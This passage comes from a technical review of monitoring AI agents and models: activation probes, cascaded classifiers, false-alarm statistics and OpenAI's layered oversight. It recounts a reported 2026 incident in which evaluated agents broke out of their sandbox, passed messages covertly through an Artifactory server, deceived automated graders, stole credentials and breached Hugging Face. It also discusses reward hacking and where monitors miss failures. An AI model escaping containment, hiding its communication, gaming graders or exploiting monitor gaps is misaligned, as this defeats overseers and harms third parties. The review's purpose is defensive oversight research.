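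Training can teach a model to respond to an intervention or to recover by itself. In *NeuReasoner* (2026), small classifiers monitor a sliding window of activations and insert a special token, which the model has learned to follow with a diagnosis and a correction. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a monitor only during training. The monitor flags a trace after two consecutive unsafe labels, and the trace is cut at the first of them. The model then practises continuing from that point and earns a reward for a safe ending. They report better resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

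### Halting at a faulty step

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested another per-step rule, a monitor that stops generation at the first step it judges faulty. The monitor is a second language model that reads each new step together with the problem and all earlier steps. Its prompt lists nine types of fault, including calculation errors, missing constraints and loops.

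The test set had 450 faulty traces. With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, the method identified the exact step of the first fault in 87.11% of them, compared with 68% for a process reward model. Without the list of faults in the prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell to 63.11%, and it located only 2% of loops. Missing constraints were the hardest fault to locate, with 42% accuracy even when the prompt included the list.

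The monitor flagged 2 of 193 healthy traces, or 1.04%, so the true rate could be nearly 4%. Longer traces would probably trigger more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor for live attacks, although it had located only 68.67% of the faults. An attack that plants faulty reasoning in the prompt made DeepSeek-V3.2 answer wrongly 78% of the time without the monitor and never with it. Halting the model prevents the wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one, so the user still needs to retry or use another model.

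The monitor runs in parallel with the model, which keeps the delay small. Under that attack, responses took 4% longer than responses without an attack. Under an attack that traps a small DeepSeek model in a loop, halting cut the average response time from over 428 seconds to less than 4. In one case, a different model looped without writing any blank lines, which the monitor needs to separate steps, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step and the response took 50 seconds instead of 42. A limit on the number of tokens between checks would avoid this.

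### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

Monitoring everything with a large language model takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by using a probe first. Their probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. With 1% false alarms, it caught 43% of these conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe's performance is too weak for blocking users, but it uses about a millionth of the computation.

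They passed the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. This usually matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. For example, combining the probe with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama run on 40% of the cases worked as well as running that Llama alone on all of them. The combination did not beat the best large monitor. The median rule also suits their test sets, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. In traffic where only 1% are high-stakes, the median would fall among clearly harmless cases, and the rule would send the language model the wrong ones.

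Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by using two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They clear a prompt if the probe's score is low, flag it if the score is high and ask a language model about anything in between. To choose thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and deferring about 8% of prompts lowered the error further. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The rule resembles Wald's test, but it consults a language model when the score is inconclusive instead of taking another observation. It also makes only one decision per prompt and does not monitor the response as it is generated.

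*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the response as the model writes it. A linear probe produces a smoothed score at each token, and a high score sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A probe that refused everything it flagged would have needed a far stricter threshold. In a separate test, human attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier version. Six vulnerabilities are too few to conclude that the newer version is safer.

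*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives that, in a two-stage system, the first check saves compute if the share of cases it settles exceeds the ratio of its compute to the second check's. In the earlier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and settled 90% of cases, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of cases reduces this to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

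A second check improves accuracy only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 1% of traces fail, the first check catches 80% of them and flags 5% of healthy traces, and the second catches 90% and flags 2%. Only 14% of the first check's alarms are correct. If the two checks' errors are independent, 88% of the alarms confirmed by the second check are correct, but the share of failing traces caught falls from 80% to 72%. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If they always do, the second check adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which favours pairing different kinds of monitor.

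Most of these systems do not use a sequential test. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues use one score per conversation or prompt. *StepShield* (2026) applies a confidence band to each step of an agent's work. Fixed rules settle 74.2% of steps, and a language model judges the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a smoothed score that accumulates some evidence, but its threshold has no sequential error guarantee. *D^2-Monitor* (2026) counts the steps at which a probe that takes little compute is uncertain, and escalates to a stronger probe when the count is high enough. It works on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it token by token.

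Shaikh's method comes closest to Wald's test. It adds up log-likelihood ratios to update the probability that the weaker model will succeed, and escalates when that probability falls below a threshold. In a simulation with 40 steps, the best threshold was 2% to 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. Waiting was worthwhile because another step cost little and provided more evidence. This policy reached 96.0% accuracy at a cost of 0.111 per task, compared with 95.9% at 0.140 for a rule that always waited for the full answer. The accuracy figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes independent signals and a stronger model that does equally well on every task.

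A first test with real models escalated coding tasks from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one. Escalating during generation again did better than waiting for the full answer at equal cost, although this test used a constant threshold instead of the optimal schedule. Both approaches depend on failing traces looking different from successful ones. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated fewer tasks because those failures looked safe.

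## What is known of monitors in deployed systems

Most of what is publicly known about deployed monitors comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI has described how it monitors agents working inside the company. Anthropic and Google have described classifiers for detecting misuse by their users.

### OpenAI's layers

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with a GPT-5.4 model, which read an agent's tool use and reasoning only after the session had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can uncover a pattern of bad behaviour, but it can't stop the session in which the behaviour occurs.

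By August OpenAI was also monitoring its models during generation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more computation than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, labels the activation probes layer 0, a model-based reviewer layer 1, an investigative agent layer 2 and automated investigation layer 3. People respond to the cases these layers pass on.

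Only the first layer has to decide at every token, so it is the natural place for CUSUM or an e-process. The later layers can take longer and use more context.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Previously, it monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest. Coverage matters as much as the monitor's quality. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures in the workloads it covers has an overall power of only 45% if those workloads contain half of all failures.

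OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Linear probes need very little, so the later layers probably use most of the added compute. If the probes flagged fewer cases, monitoring would use less compute, but the investigators would also miss every failure that the probes did not flag.

### From alarm to pause

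OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The first 30 minutes are counted from when the system detects the problem, so they are not a detection delay in the sense used for CUSUM. The total time from onset to pause also includes the time the probes take to detect it. The response can still take far longer than the detection. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without interruption writes 90,000 tokens in half an hour and 180,000 in an hour, whereas the CUSUM delays calculated earlier for a reasonably strong signal were below 30 tokens. Making such a test a few tokens faster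 gains nothing if the next step is to wake someone up, though it could matter a great deal if the alarm stopped the agent automatically. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page.

The pause rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. That is sensible for a suspected sandbox escape, but it means that every false alarm the teams can't explain in time interrupts an experiment.

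OpenAI evaluates the system through tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to get past the monitor. Tests on recorded incidents estimate power only for known failures. Audits can find failures that nobody had noticed, and only red-teaming tests the monitor against attempts adapted to it.

### Would it have caught the Hugging Face breach?

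The most concrete claim about the system concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents broke out of their isolated environment through Artifactory, a server that gave them access to software packages. While looking for solutions to their tasks, they then broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

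In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about some of their attempts to deceive the automated graders, but it is weak evidence of the monitor's power. One success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true power of only 5%. The monitor's developers also had the chance to learn from the incident before testing on it, so the test did not show whether the monitor would catch an unseen failure. It is also unknown from this claim how many healthy traces the same settings would have flagged.

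A faster alarm might not have been enough either, because people had already received several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response remain unaware of the board's significance into July |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
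| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after Artifactory fails | Responders take the compromised server offline, and cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, a much longer lead than the day or so that OpenAI attributes to its new monitoring. It concerned an earlier compromise of Artifactory, and the agents later used a different vulnerability to get out. But the responders had correctly identified the source and failed to stop the evaluation.

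The new pause rule may therefore matter more than the new probes. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, the agents stole credentials, read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a machine outside their container. If the 12:03 alert had set a 30-minute deadline, the teams would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents stole the credentials at 14:43. This assumes the alert would have been severe enough to trigger a page.

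OpenAI also tested *auto-review*, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The reviewer can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on traces from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace. It has an advantage over the paging system because it acts before the harm, and a false alarm delays one action instead of halting an experiment.

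### Probes for reward hacking

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour in three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of traces on three common agent benchmarks. These rates are high partly because Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include copying a solution from memory, but also recognising that the task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests.

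The researchers found the internal signal with a simple method called *difference in means*. They used simple synthetic code examples and took

w = (average activation with reward hacking) − (average activation without it).

A linear probe scores a new activation vector h as w·h, which a monitor can easily calculate at every token. Goodfire says that using a second language model to judge outputs is slow and prohibitively expensive at scale. It also reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models reading the chain of thought, and that they worked well beyond their training data.

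To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat. The direction therefore seems to track the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the synthetic code. But both passages only describe cheating, so a probe based on this direction alone might raise a false alarm when an agent reviews someone else's code for cheats.

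Where reward hacking is rarer, a smaller share of the probes' alarms would be correct. Calibrating e-valuator is harder when failures are common, because it requires healthy traces. A 1% limit requires 299 of them, which takes about 7,500 attempts to collect at a failure rate of 96%.

Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs while a hack is in progress and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. The second use doesn't need a quick or very accurate alarm for each trace, since a faulty task would produce flags across many attempts. ExploitGym supports the idea. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

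### Streaming classifiers on user traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which checks responses as the model writes them, flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal in its month-long trial.

The system's flag rate of 0.05% limits its false-alarm rate without anyone having to label the traffic. In a million exchanges it would flag 500, and even if all 500 were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be false. The flag rate doesn't measure power, though, because the 500 flags could include all of the harmful exchanges or none.

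The system's probe smooths its scores, which usually means averaging them over the last few tokens or keeping a running average that gives older tokens less weight. Smoothing removes isolated spikes, but it also discards evidence that CUSUM would keep. Suppose a monitor averages the last 16 readings in responses of 1,000 tokens, and the readings are independent and normally distributed. The designer can limit each window's false-alarm probability to 0.00005%, which ensures that at most 0.05% of healthy responses trigger a flag, however the windows overlap. A failure that raises the readings by half a standard deviation then has a 0.2% chance of crossing the threshold in any given window. A CUSUM designed for that shift, with the same limit on false alarms per response, would detect it after about 116 tokens.

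Anthropic's probe passed 5.5% of responses to its second check. Raising the limit from 0.05% to that share increases the chance of crossing the threshold in a given window from 0.2% to 3%. Detection of faults with a strong signal improves proportionally less, because the strict threshold already catches many of them.

Google's probes for Gemini make one decision per prompt, which avoids repeated checks within a response, but false alarms still accumulate if the operator acts on a user's whole history. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per prompt and independent errors, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. That may be tolerable if a flag only starts a second check, but it is far too high if a flag suspends the account.

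### One failure in ten thousand

Even a good monitor performs poorly when failures are very rare. Suppose a two-stage monitor checks a million traces, 100 of which are failing. The first stage has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 80%. The second stage checks only the traces that the first flagged, and has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%.

| Stage | Healthy traces | Failing traces | Share failing |
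|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 100 | 72 | 42% |
| Flagged by both, second stage wrongly flags 20% of healthy traces it receives | 2,000 | 72 | 3.5% |

If the errors are independent, the second stage reduces about 10,000 alarms, too many to review, to 172, of which more than two in five are correct. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 86 hours.

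The last row is closer to what an operator should expect. The healthy traces that the first stage passes on are the ones that look most like failures, such as an agent legitimately testing a company's security or a conversation about how to detect cheating. A language model may well flag them for the same features. If so, its 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its error rate on the traces it receives. At an error rate of 20%, the reviewers face 2,072 alarms and more than 1,000 hours of work.

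Dependence between the two stages can help on failing traces. If the first stage flags the 80 most obvious of 100 failures, the second may flag nearly all of those 80, rather than the 90% expected if the stages were independent. The combined power still can't exceed 80%, because the 20 subtler failures never reach the second stage.

To find out how the stages work together, the operator has to measure the second stage's error rates on traces the first has flagged. Operators can also give the stages different evidence, as in the earlier experiments that paired probes with language models. An investigator that checks network logs to see whether an agent reached a forbidden server may be less likely to repeat the probe's mistake than one that rereads the same text.

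Repeated readings from the same trace can also overcome a low base rate. Suppose a reviewer such as auto-review blocks 60% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. If all the reviewed actions in a failing trace are dangerous and all those in a healthy trace are harmless, each block has a likelihood ratio of 60. With one failing trace in 10,000, the probability of failure is 0.6% after one block, 26% after two in a row and 96% after three. A monitor that treats every block separately doesn't combine this evidence. The calculation again assumes that the readings are independent, but an agent doing legitimate security work could easily be blocked three times for the same innocent reason. The designer would need to estimate the likelihood ratio for the second and third blocks from healthy traces that had already triggered one.

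### Who publishes an error guarantee

Anthropic and Google report averages or error rates at chosen thresholds for their classifiers, but no sequential error guarantee. OpenAI's August description of its monitor gives the coverage, target for alerts and computing requirements, but no false-alarm rate or statistical power. The guarantees that limit false alarms over a whole trace come from research methods, such as e-valuator and the calibrated thresholds of Schirmer and colleagues, whose developers tested them on benchmarks.

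These monitors may work well even without a guarantee. An average over millions of real exchanges can estimate the current false-alarm rate better than a guarantee calculated from 299 benchmark traces. But outsiders can't tell from that average how the rate would change with longer responses, different users or a new threshold.

A company with a lot of traffic could easily add a guarantee on its false-alarm rate. The binomial rule needs 5,990 healthy traces to limit false alarms to 0.05% of such traces with 95% confidence. The company could use unlabelled traffic if nearly all of it is healthy and failing traces tend to score higher. An occasional failure in the calibration set would then only raise the threshold, which would reduce the power to detect failures, but the false-alarm limit would still hold for traffic of the same kind. The company would have to calibrate the complete system,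 including every later layer, because a limit on the probes alone doesn't determine how often people get paged.

Guaranteeing power is harder because it requires a representative set of failures. Simulated attacks can substitute for real failures, but nobody knows how closely they resemble the ones a monitor will miss.

*Technical primer* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It also notes that the potential harm from a mistake grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task. An operator can therefore choose thresholds and responses separately for each setting. If an agent can reach critical infrastructure, it may be worth blocking actions before they run and accepting many false alarms, whereas a review after the session could be enough for an agent that drafts text in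 a closed environment.

The institute defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A company could improve its monitoring by recording more evidence, without changing its statistical test. OpenAI, for example, is adding sensors to the machines that run its agents, as well as tripwires designed to reveal intruders.

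### Failures that nobody has labelled

Deployment figures are least informative about missed failures, and the random audits described earlier help little when failures are very rare. In the million-trace example, suppose the operator audits 10,000 traces that did not end in an alarm and finds no failures. At 95% confidence, up to 0.03% of such traces could still be failing, or about 300 in the million. Since the monitor caught 72 failures, its power could be anywhere from about 19% to 100%, even though the audit puts a tight limit on the rate of missed failures.

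The Hugging Face investigation shows that failures can stay hidden until an incident prompts a search. Agents first posted on the Artifactory board on 12 May, two months before the breach. OpenAI searched old reasoning traces only after the breach, and found that agents had also learned to use improvised channels during training. An estimate of the monitor's power made in June would have left out any such traces that had gone unnoticed.

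Companies also choose which incidents and tests to publish. A company that ran a monitor with 50% power on ten past incidents would almost always have a success to describe, since the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1% if the outcomes are independent. The Hugging Face breach was the obvious incident for OpenAI to test, so there is no need to suspect the company of picking a success in this way. But readers can only learn a monitor's power from a list of incidents if they know how the company compiled the list and how many the monitor missed. OpenAI did disclose the alarms its staff had failed to act on, which made the monitor's role much easier to judge than from the counterfactual alone. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

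Even an accurate figure can become outdated as traffic changes. In one of the training runs for the model that drove the breach, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while the rate of serious cases rose sharply. A CUSUM on the overall rate would have had almost nothing to detect, but one on serious cases might have raised an alarm. To use it, the operator would have needed a monitor that could recognise serious cases, and would have had to start counting them separately before the change.

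Longer reasoning also changes the base rate of failure. The share of agents that took part in the message board grew as OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A failure rate measured on short traces may therefore be too low for the same model with a larger token budget. This also casts doubt on Shiryaev's assumption that the chance of failure is the same at every step.

The agents also influenced one another through the board, so their traces were not independent samples. One agent's discovery could cause many others to fail in the same way. Ten thousand traces from such a group contain much less information about the monitor's error rates than ten thousand independent ones. This dependence can make detection easier, because catching one agent may be enough to expose the whole group, but the monitor can also miss every agent's failure if they share a method it doesn't recognise.

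A new model can also change how well a monitor works. Taylor and colleagues found that some properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than the UK institute had expected. A developer therefore has to measure the monitor's power again for each new model, even if the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has stayed the same.
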